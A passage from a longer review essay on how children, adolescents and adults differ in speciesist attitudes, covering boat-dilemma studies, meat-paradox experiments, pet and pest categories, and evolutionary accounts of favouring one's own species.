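The adult attitude may develop after the age of nine, and Wilks and Caviola suggest adolescence, but the data are also compatible with a slow rise that begins much earlier. The correlation of .12 between age and score corresponds to about 0.6 points a year, because the children's scores had a standard deviation of 6.66 points and their ages one of 1.36 years (.12 × 6.66 / 1.36). The American adults scored 9.65 points higher than the children for dogs, so a child of seven or eight whose score rose by 0.6 points a year would reach the adult score at about 24. A study of 207 children over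 a range of only five years cannot distinguish such a rise from no change.

Pigs fit this account less well. A correlation of .04 corresponds to about 0.2 points a year, so a child would need some 40 years to close the gap with adults at that rate. If that estimate is about right, the change must speed up after age nine, at least for animals that people eat.

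## Why do children and adults answer differently?

Wilks and Caviola think people learn from their society to put humans first. At least four other factors could explain why adults choose humans over animals more often than children do in the boat and train dilemmas. Young children may not yet grasp that helping can require sacrifice, or that rescuing one individual can mean abandoning another. They may treat options alike whatever the options are. Their ideas of kinship and distance may still be forming. Or today's children may belong to a generation that thinks more highly of animals than older generations do and will continue to as it ages.

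| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learning adult norms | Children start out similar everywhere, then move towards the adults around them |
| Late understanding of costs and trade-offs | Children change at about the same age in every culture, once they understand trade-offs |
| Treating options equally | Young children also rank strangers level with family, and objects level with living things |
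| Changing concepts of distance and kinship | Children who distinguish relatives from strangers least clearly have the widest moral circles |
| Differences between generations | Individuals change little, and today's ten-year-olds keep their views as adults |

### Strangers in five countries

Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that growing up can narrow the moral circle. Much of their evidence is about people. If young children are also unusually generous towards distant humans, their answers about dogs may reflect a wider pattern that has little to do with species.

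In one experiment, children aged five to ten in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda heard stories about a child who had fallen over or was hungry. A parent, a friend or a stranger was nearby, and the researchers asked whether that person had to help. In every country the younger children thought all three had to help. Older German and American children thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still expected friends and strangers to help, and older Ugandan children expected it even more than younger ones.

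This is good evidence for learning. A ten-year-old in Uganda presumably knows as well as one in Germany that helping takes effort and that strangers are not family, so a growing understanding of effort or kinship would not lead them to opposite conclusions. However, the stories included no animals, and nobody had to choose between victims. Five-year-olds may also say yes to most questions like "does she have to help?", which would make their moral circle look wide in all five countries.

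The reasons children give make it less likely that they are simply agreeing with what they are asked. In an American study of whether bystanders must help people far away, younger children mentioned the victim's feelings or a possible broken leg, while older children tended to say that people may choose what they do. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the older children had absorbed their culture's individualism. They also suggest that younger children see the same accident as more serious, which would make them more likely to say that bystanders must help, even if younger and older children care about the same people.

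However, children also give more stickers to strangers as they get older, and will sacrifice more of their own to correct an unfair division. Marshall and colleagues therefore limit their claim to judgements about who must help or protect whom. They give the example of the Titanic, whose crew put women into lifeboats before men at a time when American women could not vote. Similarly, a child who rescues the dogs in the boat dilemmas may be protecting the helpless without thinking that dogs and people have equal standing.

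### Do young children treat everything alike?

Late understanding of trade-offs could explain why children and adults answered the stories about bystanders differently, since those stories mentioned no cost. It fits the boat dilemmas less well, because an assistant told the children in the practice round what would happen to whatever they left behind. Younger children also seem able to handle such choices. Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, gave trolley dilemmas to three- to six-year-olds and found that their answers resembled their mothers'. Mothers and children share genes as well as a home, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the children learned their answers. But it makes the dilemmas with animals more puzzling, because most American children of five to nine would not save one person over several dogs, while most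 American mothers presumably would.

In the original results of *The developmental origins of moral concern*, children did not treat everything alike. Neldner and colleagues gave 24 pictures and a mat with three rings to 151 Australian children aged four to ten. Children put a picture in the inner ring if they cared about it a lot, in the middle ring if they cared a little and in the outer ring if they did not care at all. At every age they cared more about family than about other members of their own group, and more about their own group than about outsiders. Neither gap changed reliably with age. Younger children used the outer ring more than older ones did, and children of all ages cared less about bullies and other villains than about objects such as shoes.

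These results also count against a simple version of the kinship explanation, since even four-year-olds knew how to put their family first. A subtler version could still be true, because the bystander stories were about duties, and a child may love her mother more than a stranger without yet believing that mothers have special duties. It is harder to see how kinship could explain the answers about dogs and pigs, because five-year-olds already know that neither is a person.

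In Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom's *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, children on the whole thought that robots had moral standing, but older children thought so less and tended to deny that robots could feel. Children may therefore begin by granting moral standing to anything that behaves a little like a person. Moral concern for robots fell along with belief in their feelings, but a loss of belief in animal minds probably cannot explain the adults' answers in the boat study, because children and adults there had similar views of animal minds.

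In Neldner and colleagues' 2018 data, the preference for humans grew with age, and this seems to be largely because older children cared more about vulnerable people. The odds of being placed nearer the centre of the moral circle were about 1.2 times as high for a person as for another living thing among younger children, and about 1.8 times as high among older ones. Concern rose with age for sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, while cats were the only animals for which it fell significantly. Later papers make these results look more like a general decline in concern for animals than they were. Marshall and colleagues cite them, together with a later study by Neldner's group, for the claim that four-year-olds put more animals at the centre of the moral circle than ten-year-olds do, and ten-year-olds more people.

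The gap between pets and food animals shrank over the same years, from odds of about 5.8 to 2.7. If children under ten were learning to see some animals as friends and others as food, the gap should have grown. With only about 20 children of each age, though, the study could easily have missed a modest fall in concern for any one animal, and the researchers acknowledge that younger children may have sorted the pictures by how familiar or likeable they were.

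### Kicking a brother and kicking an opossum

Children favour animals more when they judge harm than when they sort pictures. Children in the study by Sommer and colleagues (2019) thought hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child. In *Vegetarian and Nonvegetarian Children's Judgments of Harm to Animals and Humans*, Hussar and Harris showed 60 American children aged seven to twelve cards on which someone kicked a victim, threw a rock at it or pulled part of its body. The children rated each act from "OK" to "very, very bad". On average, they rated attacks on pets as the worst, followed by attacks on wild animals, farm animals and people.

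The researchers had expected the opposite order for people and animals, and they had expected vegetarians to be stricter about animals. Forty of the children were vegetarian, half of them in families that ate meat, but diet made no significant difference. Age made no significant difference either, although a sample this small could miss a gradual change.

When children judged an attack on an animal and an attack on a person differently, Hussar and Harris asked why. The most common reason, at 38 percent, was that the animal was weak or small (an opossum "would go flying"). Another 20 percent said that the animal had done nothing to deserve it, 22 percent worried that the victim might fight back, and only 13 percent mentioned affection. These reasons suggest that the children were judging how cruel the act was rather than whose life matters more. The human victims were a brother, a sister and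 a classmate, and most children with siblings know that a kick at home is often provoked and rarely does lasting damage. The study shows that children take cruelty to animals seriously, but it cannot show that they do so more than adults, because it included no adults, who might well also think that kicking a kitten is worse than kicking a brother.

### Between ten and eighteen

If the attitude changes after the age of nine, we should be able to see how during the teenage years. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) compared 479 people in Britain: 119 children (mostly aged 9 to 11), 181 young adults (18 to 21) and 179 older adults (29 to 59). They rewrote the Speciesism Scale in simpler language and asked how well people should treat various animals and whether eating animals was okay. They also asked each participant to sort pictures, including one of a pig,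 cow or chicken, into boxes for food, pets or objects.

| Measure | Ages 9–11 | Ages 18–21 | Ages 29–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism score (1 to 7) | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| How well people should treat dogs (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How well people should treat pigs (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How okay it is to eat animals (1 to 6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| Sorted the farm animal as food instead of a pet | 51% | 67% | 80% |

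The three groups agreed about dogs, but the children differed from the other two groups on everything else. The children did rank species, wanting people to treat dogs slightly better than pigs, chimpanzees better than pigs, and pigs better than rats, but they put pigs much closer to dogs than adults did. McGuire and colleagues therefore go too far in inferring that children have not yet begun to value individuals by species in late childhood.

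The sorting task measures beliefs about how people use animals, not judgments of moral worth. The instructions told participants to choose the food box if they thought people ate what was in the picture, and the pet box if people kept it as a pet. A child who has met a pet chicken and eaten chicken nuggets could truthfully choose either. Adults who chose "food" had higher speciesism scores (*r* = .25), but children showed no such link (−.04). The researchers report no significant difference between young and older adults on this task, although by their own counts (116 of 173 young adults against 132 of 164 older adults) a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. How often people sort farm animals as food may therefore keep rising after 21, while speciesism scores do not.

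The researchers had planned to include adolescents, but the coronavirus lockdown stopped them. Their later paper, *How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (McGuire, Fry and Faber, 2025), surprisingly found that 89 adolescents with an average age of 13.5 were more speciesist than 113 adults and thought that farmed animals deserved worse treatment. The two groups did not differ on whether eating meat was justified, and the adolescents were less likely to say that society classes farm animals as food.

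*How Do Children Value Animals?*, by Neldner and Wilks, describes animals' moral standing as high in early childhood and falling through late childhood and adolescence into adulthood. If the British results are right, it falls further and then partly recovers. Neither a steady rise in speciesism with age nor the simplest form of learning, in which children drift towards the adult average and stop there, predicts that pattern.

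*Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports the same peak. Adolescents scored 0.62 points higher than children and 0.49 points higher than adults, after adjusting for gender and views on eating meat. But this is probably not independent confirmation, because the samples may overlap. Both papers have 113 adults with an average age of about 44. The paper's finding that children and adults did not differ is even weaker. The analysis covered only 202 of the 289 participants, and its margins of error are about as wide as 13 children would produce, though 100 took part. The comparison of 119 children with 360 adults in *The Development of Speciesism* is much better evidence on that point.

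### Why might teenagers overshoot?

McGuire, Fry and Faber suggest that adolescents rely on species to begin making sense of how society treats different animals. On this view, they learn the rule before its exceptions, as a child who has just learned to form past tenses says "goed". Another explanation is that eating animals does not conflict with young children's care for them, because the children know little about how farms and slaughterhouses work and do not choose their own meals. Teenagers know more and choose more of their food, so they face this conflict, which they can relieve by giving up meat or by deciding that animals matter less. Consistent with this explanation, adolescents and adults were more likely than children to defend meat by saying that farmers can slaughter animals humanely, an argument that requires knowing about slaughter.

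Neither account explains by itself why speciesism would fall again in adulthood. Adults may find justifications that do not require a low opinion of animals. The setting may also matter, because the adolescents answered in classrooms and the adults answered online. Adolescents may not want to seem sentimental about animals in front of their classmates.

Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, studied 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. Children who ate meat and children who did not gave similar answers, but the two groups' answers diverged at older ages. From about age ten, meat-eaters were more likely to approve of eating animals than to disapprove, and their approval rose fastest at around 14. Their speciesism rose fastest at around 17, although the data are compatible with any age from 13 to 22. Vegetarians and vegans of all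 ages had low scores.

If people came to think less of animals simply because their minds matured, vegetarians should have changed too, unless maturing also makes some people vegetarian. But the vegetarians' low scores may be due to selection. A teenager who never comes to think less of animals is more likely to give up meat and so join the vegetarian group. Bagus and colleagues also advertised their adult survey in vegetarian and vegan forums, where people with strong views on animals gather.

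Another problem with the age of 17 is that participants up to 18 answered on paper at school, using the children's version of the Speciesism Scale, while the adults found the survey through social media and used the adult version. The children's version describes animals as "worth less than humans", while in the adult version they "always count for less" morally. A jump in the scores near 18 could therefore come partly from the change in questionnaire and recruitment. This problem affects the earlier rise in approval of meat less, because everyone answered the same question about it.

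### Growing older or being born later?

These studies all compare different people of different ages, so none can show that anyone changed. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of attitudes to farm animals, reports that older people generally show less concern for animals than younger people do. Some scholars attribute this to the history each generation has lived through, and others to changes in people as they age.

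The British results count against a simple generational trend. If each new generation thought better of animals, adolescents and people aged 18 to 21 should be less speciesist than older adults. Instead, adolescents scored above adults, and people aged 18 to 21 were if anything slightly more speciesist than those aged 29 to 59. A generational account could survive only if attitudes had shifted abruptly among people born in about 2010. Even that is doubtful, because British children who were nine to eleven when the pandemic began were eleven to fourteen in mid-2022, when the adolescents took part in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*. The adolescents therefore share some birth years with the children, who scored below adults. This is suggestive at best, because the two groups contained different individuals and the papers do not give separate scores for the youngest adolescents.

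Comparing averages also hides how individuals change. Suppose ten children each switch overnight from saving the dogs to saving the human, one at each age from eleven to twenty. Their average would rise steadily, although no child changed gradually. Gradual change in individuals would suggest years of absorbing other people's attitudes, while sudden switches would suggest particular events, such as learning where meat comes from or starting at a new school.

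### Following the same children

To find out why, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, ideally starting with several ages at once. They could recruit groups aged 6, 10, 14 and 18 and test each group every year for at least four years. They could then compare the youngest group at age ten with the group that started at that age. Any difference between the two would come from their generation or recent events. Changes within a group would come from ageing or recent events.

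No study design can completely separate the effects of age, birth year and the year of the survey, because any two of them determine the third. Steady trends in two of them can therefore look like a trend in the third. A peak is easier to interpret. If speciesism rose at 14 and fell by 20 in groups that reached 14 in different years, the cause would almost certainly be age.

A study that followed the same children for four years would not have to be enormous. Suppose their scores for dogs in the boat dilemmas rose by only 0.6 points a year, a slow rise consistent with the American data, or 2.4 points in total, with the same standard deviation of 6.66. If a child's first and last scores correlated at .5, the standard deviation of the change would be 6.66 × √(2 × (1 − .5)), or 6.66 points. With 200 children, the average change would have a standard error of 6.66 / √200, or about 0.47. The rise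 would be about five times the standard error, which is easy to detect. The main obstacles are the wait and the children who drop out.

To distinguish learning from the other explanations, the researchers would need to study communities that treat animals differently and record what each child's parents and classmates think. Friends resemble one another partly because similar children become friends, so the best evidence would come from schools that assign pupils to new classes at random. If learning matters, children placed with more speciesist classmates should become more speciesist.

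To test the rival explanations, the researchers should also measure each year how well children understand trade-offs, what they know about farming, and whether they rank relatives above strangers and people above robots. If understanding trade-offs explains the change, children should start putting humans first soon after they pass the trade-off tests, whatever their parents think. The questions and setting would have to stay the same throughout, which is hard with participants aged six to 22.

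A cheaper first step would be to retest the 207 American children from the first boat study. They were five to nine when they took part, and the study was published in January 2021, so the youngest are now over ten and the oldest are at least 15. If they have changed as the British comparisons suggest, many who chose to save the dogs should now choose to save the person.

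## How do people learn which animals are pets, pests or food?

Between the ages of five and fifteen, children learn how the adults around them use animals. British children learn that people eat pigs, keep dogs and poison rats, although all three animals are clever and feel pain. Psychologists have proposed an explanation of how such lessons change moral views. A culture assigns a species to a category such as food, and the category changes how much feeling and moral worth people see in the animal. Under this proposal, habitually using the animal that way then makes the judgement seem natural.

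Which animals count as pets, pests or food differs between places and periods. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) note in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing* that Western Europeans once ate whales and seals, which few of them now regard as food. Europeans may be disgusted that Mexicans eat grasshoppers because they think of grasshoppers as pests. But people might also choose to eat certain animals because they already think little of them. To test whether the category itself changes opinions of an animal, researchers have to assign the category at random.

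### An animal that only other people eat

Bratanova and colleagues tested the effect of presenting an animal as food using Bennett's tree kangaroo, which they described as unique to Papua New Guinea. The participants were 80 Americans who had never been there. Everyone read that the kangaroo was common, and one group learned little else. A second group read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and eat these dead kangaroos, with details of how they keep the meat tender. The fourth read that local people hunt the kangaroos for food. Comparing the groups separates the effect of being food from the effects of dying and of being killed by humans.

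Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if harmed. Those who had read that people ate it expected it to suffer less, whether people hunted it or found it dead. Reading that it died in a storm, with no mention of people eating it, made no difference. The correlation between being food and the suffering rating was −.40, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.9, a large effect.

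Participants also rated how much the kangaroo deserved moral treatment, and this effect was weaker (−.19). Chance would produce a gap that size about one time in ten. Bratanova and colleagues argue that the food category lowers moral concern by lowering the suffering people expect. The results fit this account, since multiplying the effect on suffering ratings (−.40) by the strength of the link between the two ratings (.51) gives about −.20, roughly the whole effect on moral concern. But participants gave both ratings in one sitting, so someone who had already decided that the kangaroo mattered less may have lowered their rating of its suffering to match. The experiment is good evidence that presenting an animal as food changes beliefs about its pain, but only suggestive evidence that it changes beliefs about its moral worth.

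The participants were not eating tree kangaroo, so they had little guilt to relieve. Bratanova and colleagues think the food category works by directing attention. When participants completed five sentences such as "The tree kangaroo is...", those who had read about it as food mentioned edible qualities 1.65 times on average, compared with 0.03 times for the others. People thinking about how tender the meat is are probably not thinking about the animal's pain. Still, most Americans eat some animals, and they may prefer to believe that eating animals does little harm anywhere.

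### What people think of a cow they are about to eat

People who eat meat have a stronger motive to think less of animals. Most of them dislike animal suffering but eat animals, a conflict known as the meat paradox. The discomfort of acting against one's own values is called cognitive dissonance, and people can end it by giving up meat or by deciding that the animals do not feel much.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower. The snack only indirectly affected the mental states that people attributed to the cow.

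*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) tested the motive more directly in studies of Australian students. In one study, 66 meat-eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep, such as fear, joy and planning. They first rated an animal that would spend its time grazing, and later one that would be killed for meat at an abattoir. They rated the mental capacities of the animal bound for slaughter slightly lower.

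In another study, 120 students wrote an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket while looking at the food they were about to taste, which was either apples or roast beef or lamb. Only the students who expected to eat meat rated the animal's mind lower than they had rated a similar animal earlier. Both groups had thought about where meat comes from, so that alone cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that people deny animals' minds partly to make eating them comfortable. The students who lowered their ratings most also reported slightly less negative feeling (*r* = −.19).

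Later researchers have repeated parts of this work. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, gave 959 American meat-eaters the descriptions of grazing and slaughter. Reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected data. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, asked American meat-eaters to choose a meat dish to cook that week, then showed them pictures of cows or pigs. The table gives the average ratings of the animals' minds on a scale from 1 to 7.

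| Experiment | Without the reminder, or before the meal | With the reminder, or just before eating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, text about slaughter | 4.30 | 4.08 | −0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues, about to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | −0.28 |
| Bastian and colleagues, about to eat apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | −0.02 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, text about slaughter | 4.81 | 4.66 | −0.15 |
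| Tan and colleagues, first study, picture of harm | 4.84 | 4.64 | −0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture of slaughter | 4.94 | 4.76 | −0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, text about slaughter | 5.01 | 4.97 | −0.04 |

The effect is real but small. A fall of 0.15 points is the same as about one participant in seven lowering every rating by a point while nobody else changes. The two replications found close results in points on the scale, but their standardized effects were 0.30 for Jacobs and colleagues and 0.15 for the first study by Tan and colleagues. These differ because Jacobs and colleagues divided the fall by the standard deviation of individual changes, while Tan and colleagues divided it by the much larger standard deviation of the ratings.

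In the original slaughter study and the repeat by Jacobs and colleagues, everyone rated the grazing animal first, so ratings might have fallen simply because people were rating a second animal. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the students who expected apples also rated two animals and their ratings hardly changed, and Tan and colleagues still found the effect when they varied the order in their first study. In their second study, the text about slaughter had almost no effect. Participants rated cows or pigs in general instead of one particular animal, and completed a long series of questionnaires between the two ratings. Either change could have weakened a mild reminder.

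Jacobs and colleagues repeated a survey in which Bastian and colleagues had asked students about 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, but they did not repeat the experiment with the roast meat. Participants were less willing to eat animals they thought had richer minds (*r* = −.45 in the new sample and −.42 in the original). But this correlation compares animals. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people, those who saw more mind in animals overall were barely less willing to eat them (*r* = −.06). Americans seem to agree on which animals have rich minds and on which ones not to eat, but this does not show that either belief causes the other.

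What people know about an animal can also affect their appetite for its meat. According to *Why people eat animals*, people find the same meat less appetizing when they know it came from a baby animal rather than an adult.

People may also rate food animals' minds lower without feeling guilty about eating them. When 41 British students rated animals' minds, the 19 vegetarians and vegans put pigs, cows, chickens and tuna below dogs, horses, peacocks and dogfish, much as the meat-eaters did. Since they had no need to justify eating meat, they may have learned the same categories as everyone else. The sample was very small, though, and other researchers have found that vegetarians think pigs have as much mind as dogs.

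Evidence is thinnest for the claim that repetition makes the judgement more fixed. Bastian and colleagues suggest that after repeated conflicts people come to see the animals they eat differently, until eating them causes no conflict. They expect the same of butchers and farmers, who may come to regard animals as fairly mindless. This is plausible, but the experiments measured effects within a single session, so a fall of 0.2 points might disappear by the next morning or might accumulate over years of eating meat.

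### What children know about meat

Most children eat animals long before they could feel guilty about it. *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021) studied 241 children aged six to ten at primary schools in Lancashire, England, and 152 adults. Ninety-seven percent of the children ate meat at least sometimes. The researchers asked participants whether people anywhere in the world eat various animals, and the table shows how many said yes.

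| Animal | Ages 6–8 | Ages 8–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Pigs | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Sheep | 73% | 85% | 97% |
| Octopuses | 63% | 85% | 98% |
| Sharks | 48% | 58% | 82% |
| Frogs | 41% | 49% | 86% |
| Dogs | 14% | 36% | 61% |

A fifth of the younger children thought that nobody eats pigs, and some of them were probably eating pork at home. Such children get into the habit of eating meat before they learn what it is, which is a different order from the tree kangaroo experiment. According to the paper, they mostly find out between the ages of five and ten, when many children also talk to their parents about meat and a few decide to give it up. What parents say then may matter a great deal, since they can present the pig as a friend, as food or as a subject to avoid.

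The children also imagined that 19 creatures, including a human, were dying of a disease, and ranked them by which they would give medicine to first. They rated each animal on qualities such as intelligence, beauty and how "yummy" it would taste. Children of eight to ten tended to give higher priority to the animals they rated tastier (a correlation of .54), the opposite of what we would expect if classing an animal as food simply lowered its standing. Among younger children the correlation was almost zero (.02). Among adults it was .39, which could be due to chance with so few animals.

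The range of animals probably accounts for some of this. The children ranked chickens, pigs and sheep against worms, spiders and jellyfish, and a child who values a pig less than a dog may still prefer it to a worm. But taste still helped predict the older children's rankings after the researchers controlled for how similar to humans each animal seemed. The researchers suggest that children of this age start to value animals for their usefulness, which they call a possible "budding speciesism". On this interpretation, learning that an animal is food can make children more inclined to save it without making them kinder to it, much as a farmer might save his cattle first because they are useful to him.

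The results also challenge the idea that people learn to care less about food animals by denying their pain. Children thought that smaller animals would feel more pain than larger ones (*r* = −.78 between body size and pain), and their pain ratings did not reliably predict whom they would save. The wording of the question may explain some of this, because it asked about hitting, kicking or stepping on the animal, which is worse for a bee than for an elephant. But if children do not decide whom to help by how much each animal can suffer, playing down a pig's pain would do little to lower its place in their ranking. Denying pain may start to have this effect only in adolescence or later, when people link intelligence, pain and moral worth as the adults in this study did.

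Adults also defend eating meat in ways that do not depend on what pigs feel. McGuire reports in *How do we decide which animals to eat* that children who were uneasy about eating animals appealed to the animals' welfare, while adults were more likely to mention the need for protein or a natural order with humans at the top. Someone who believes in that order can accept that a pig is clever and frightened and eat it anyway. This may be one reason a reminder of slaughter changes adults' ratings of animal minds so little.

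### Pets and pests

People treat animals differently even when nobody is going to eat them, so food is not the only category that matters. *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) reports a study in which 569 people judged sadistic harm to either pets or farm animals. They condemned the harm to pets more strongly and proposed harsher prison sentences for it. Participants could not excuse the cruelty to farm animals as necessary for producing meat, because eating an animal does not require torturing it.

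The bias towards pets was stronger among meat-eaters, people who believed that humans are superior, and people without pets. The last result suggests that "pet" is a social category people apply even to animals they have never lived with, since a bias that came from love of one's own pet should have been strongest among owners. Owners may have shown less bias because keeping pets made them fonder of animals in general, or because people who are fond of animals are more likely to keep pets. The harsher punishment may also partly reflect concern for the pet's grieving family.

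People tend to give pests less moral standing than animals they like. In a British study, 73 meat-eaters and 73 vegetarians or vegans rated the moral standing of five widely loved animals (a dog, a rabbit, a robin, a ladybird and a butterfly) and five widely loathed ones (a skunk, a rat, a snake, a wasp and a spider) on a scale from 4 to 28. After adjusting for how much of a mind participants thought each animal had, meat-eaters rated the loved animals about 4.5 points higher than the loathed ones, and vegetarians and vegans rated them about 1.7 points higher. People in Britain don't eat ladybirds or wasps, so this gap has little to do with food. Vegetarians and vegans also liked most of the loathed animals more than meat-eaters did, but the study can't show whether giving up meat made them more tolerant or whether more tolerant people gave up meat.

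Not all dislike of pests comes from culture. Wasps sting, rats can spread disease, and people of all ages are quick to notice snakes. In the Lancashire study, children of six to eight tended to give less priority to animals they thought dangerous, but adults did not. Dislike of skunks in Britain is more clearly learned, because skunks do not live wild there and the British people who loathe them mostly know them by reputation.

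### Pigs below dogs, and dogs below people

If people learn to put dogs above pigs, it does not follow that they also learn to put humans above dogs. They could learn from their culture how to rank the other animals, while some common human tendency leads them to put people at the top. Similarly, societies disagree about whether a cousin is close family or almost a stranger, and children learn the local answer, but this does not show that caring about family is itself a local custom.

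The boat dilemmas suggest that these rankings are at least partly separate. American children's preference for humans over pigs almost disappeared when the animal was a dog, but adults' average bias score was only about a fifth lower for dogs than for pigs. Adults' scores were closer to the maximum, though, which narrows the measured gap. Most of the difference between adults and children applies equally to dogs, which Americans do not eat and often treat as family, so learning which animals are food cannot directly explain that part of the difference.

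Eating some animals might indirectly affect how people see the others. In the study by Loughnan and colleagues, participants who ate dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general, not just for cows. If a single snack can have that effect, even briefly, years of eating a few species might lower people's opinion of all the others, including dogs. Consistent with this, the British meat-eaters who rated animals' minds credited even horses and peacocks with less mind than the vegetarians and vegans did. But people who already saw less mind in animals may have had less reason to stop eating them.

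People might also learn "animal" as a category, as they learn "food". Caviola and colleagues suspected something similar when participants put humans before monkeys far more often than before the extraterrestrial Atlans, even though they rated the minds of monkeys and Atlans about the same. However, monkeys and Atlans differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would borrow the method of the tree kangaroo study and give everyone the same description of a newly discovered creature's body, intelligence and capacity for pain. Half the participants would read that scientists class it as an animal, and the other half that they class it as a kind of people. If the word "animal" made participants more willing to let the creature drown, at least part of the priority people give humans over animals would depend on a label. Even then, the label might matter only because people already feel that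 their own kind comes first.

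## Did evolution give people a bias towards their own species?

Even if people learn from their culture that pigs are food and dogs are friends, their underlying habit of putting humans first may come from natural selection. Selection does not generally favour traits that benefit a whole species, so most biologists reject the simplest version of this idea, which is that people evolved to help one another because it helps the species survive.

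Suppose a gene makes its carriers help any human they meet. The people they help are no more likely than anyone else to carry the gene, so carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, but only carriers lose something by helping. The gene becomes rarer, even if the species does better. Helping relatives is different, because they are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness × the recipient's benefit is greater than the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours an act that leaves the helper with one fewer surviving child if it gives a sibling more than two extra. A random stranger's relatedness is about zero, so no benefit is large enough.

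Some biologists argue that traits can also spread because they help one group outcompete another. But even ProSocial World's *Why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes*, which defends selection between groups, agrees that we should not expect people to have evolved concern for their whole species.

A preference for humans could still be a side effect of selection for helping relatives. Our ancestors had to recognise relatives by cues such as a familiar face or voice. Strangers also have human faces and voices, so feelings that evolved for family may extend weakly to anyone who looks and sounds human.

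Reciprocity could have a similar effect. People can negotiate with a stranger who may return a favour or take revenge, but not with a pig. But reciprocity alone cannot explain why most people would save a severely impaired human before a cleverer chimpanzee, since the human may also be unable to keep agreements.

Alliances explain this case better. Someone who harms an impaired person may have to face that person's family and neighbours, while a farmer who kills a pig doesn't have to fear retaliation from other pigs. People who quickly sensed who had allies would have avoided dangerous mistakes, and they would rarely have seen animals as having allies.

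Selection may also have directly discouraged concern for animals. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, point out that early human groups depended on animals for meat, skins and labour. A group that gave animals serious moral weight would have been at a disadvantage to groups that did not. This would produce a preference for humans over animals without any general concern for humanity, since the same people could have been ruthless towards neighbouring tribes.

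### Mixed teams and a memory test

Psychologists use the term coalition psychology for the evolved mental habits by which people sort others into allies and outsiders. The best-known evidence for it concerns race. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) argued in *Can race be erased?* that people could not have evolved to notice race as such, because our ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. Our ancestors did need to know who sided with whom, so the mind may pick up any visible feature that predicts alliances, such as skin colour in a segregated society.

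To test this, Kurzban and colleagues showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two Black and two white players. The students saw 24 hostile remarks, such as an accusation that the other side had started it, for 8.5 seconds each, alongside a photograph of the speaker. They then had to remember who said what. People who sort speakers by race tend to confuse players of the same race, while people who sort by team tend to confuse teammates. The size of this tendency gives a score that is 0 when people do not sort that way and at most 1.

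When all the players wore the same colour, the students sorted them more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, they sorted more by team (0.79) than by race (0.49). With a new set of faces, coloured shirts reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, a level that chance could explain. Sorting by sex hardly changed. Kurzban and colleagues concluded that less than four minutes in a setting where race did not predict alliances was enough to weaken a lifelong habit of sorting people by race.

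The experiment did not show this. In *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, Pietraszewski (2021) noticed that the teams were racially mixed in both versions, so the researchers had varied only the shirts. They had also used a faulty correction for chance errors. In his study of 396 students, Pietraszewski added the missing comparison, in which people with the same faces and shirts made similarly hostile remarks but belonged to no team.

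| What participants saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile remarks, no teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, with shirt colours visible during the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

In the last version, participants could match remarks to shirts without remembering the speaker, which probably exaggerates the effect. The other two versions still show a clear fall in sorting by race and little or none in sorting by sex, so the original conclusion seems right. The fall in sorting by race doesn't require conflict either. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that peaceful cooperation between people of different races also reduced it, and sometimes eliminated sorting by race altogether.

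These experiments measured how people sort others into groups, not whom they would help. Their results also don't apply straightforwardly to species. Our ancestors may never have met another race, but they met other species every day and needed to tell prey, predators and people apart. Species may therefore be more like sex, a category that people notice regardless of who is allied with whom. If so, a person who hunts with dogs will always notice that they are dogs, but may still come to treat them as allies.

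### Are animals another tribe?

Jaquet claims in *Speciesism and Tribalism* that speciesism is largely a form of tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. He distinguishes tribalism from friendship and love of family because its function is to make strangers cooperate in groups too large for everyone to know each other. He leaves open whether this tendency evolved directly or as a by-product. He also uses this origin to argue that the belief in human priority is unjustified, but his claim about the origin could be true even if that argument fails.

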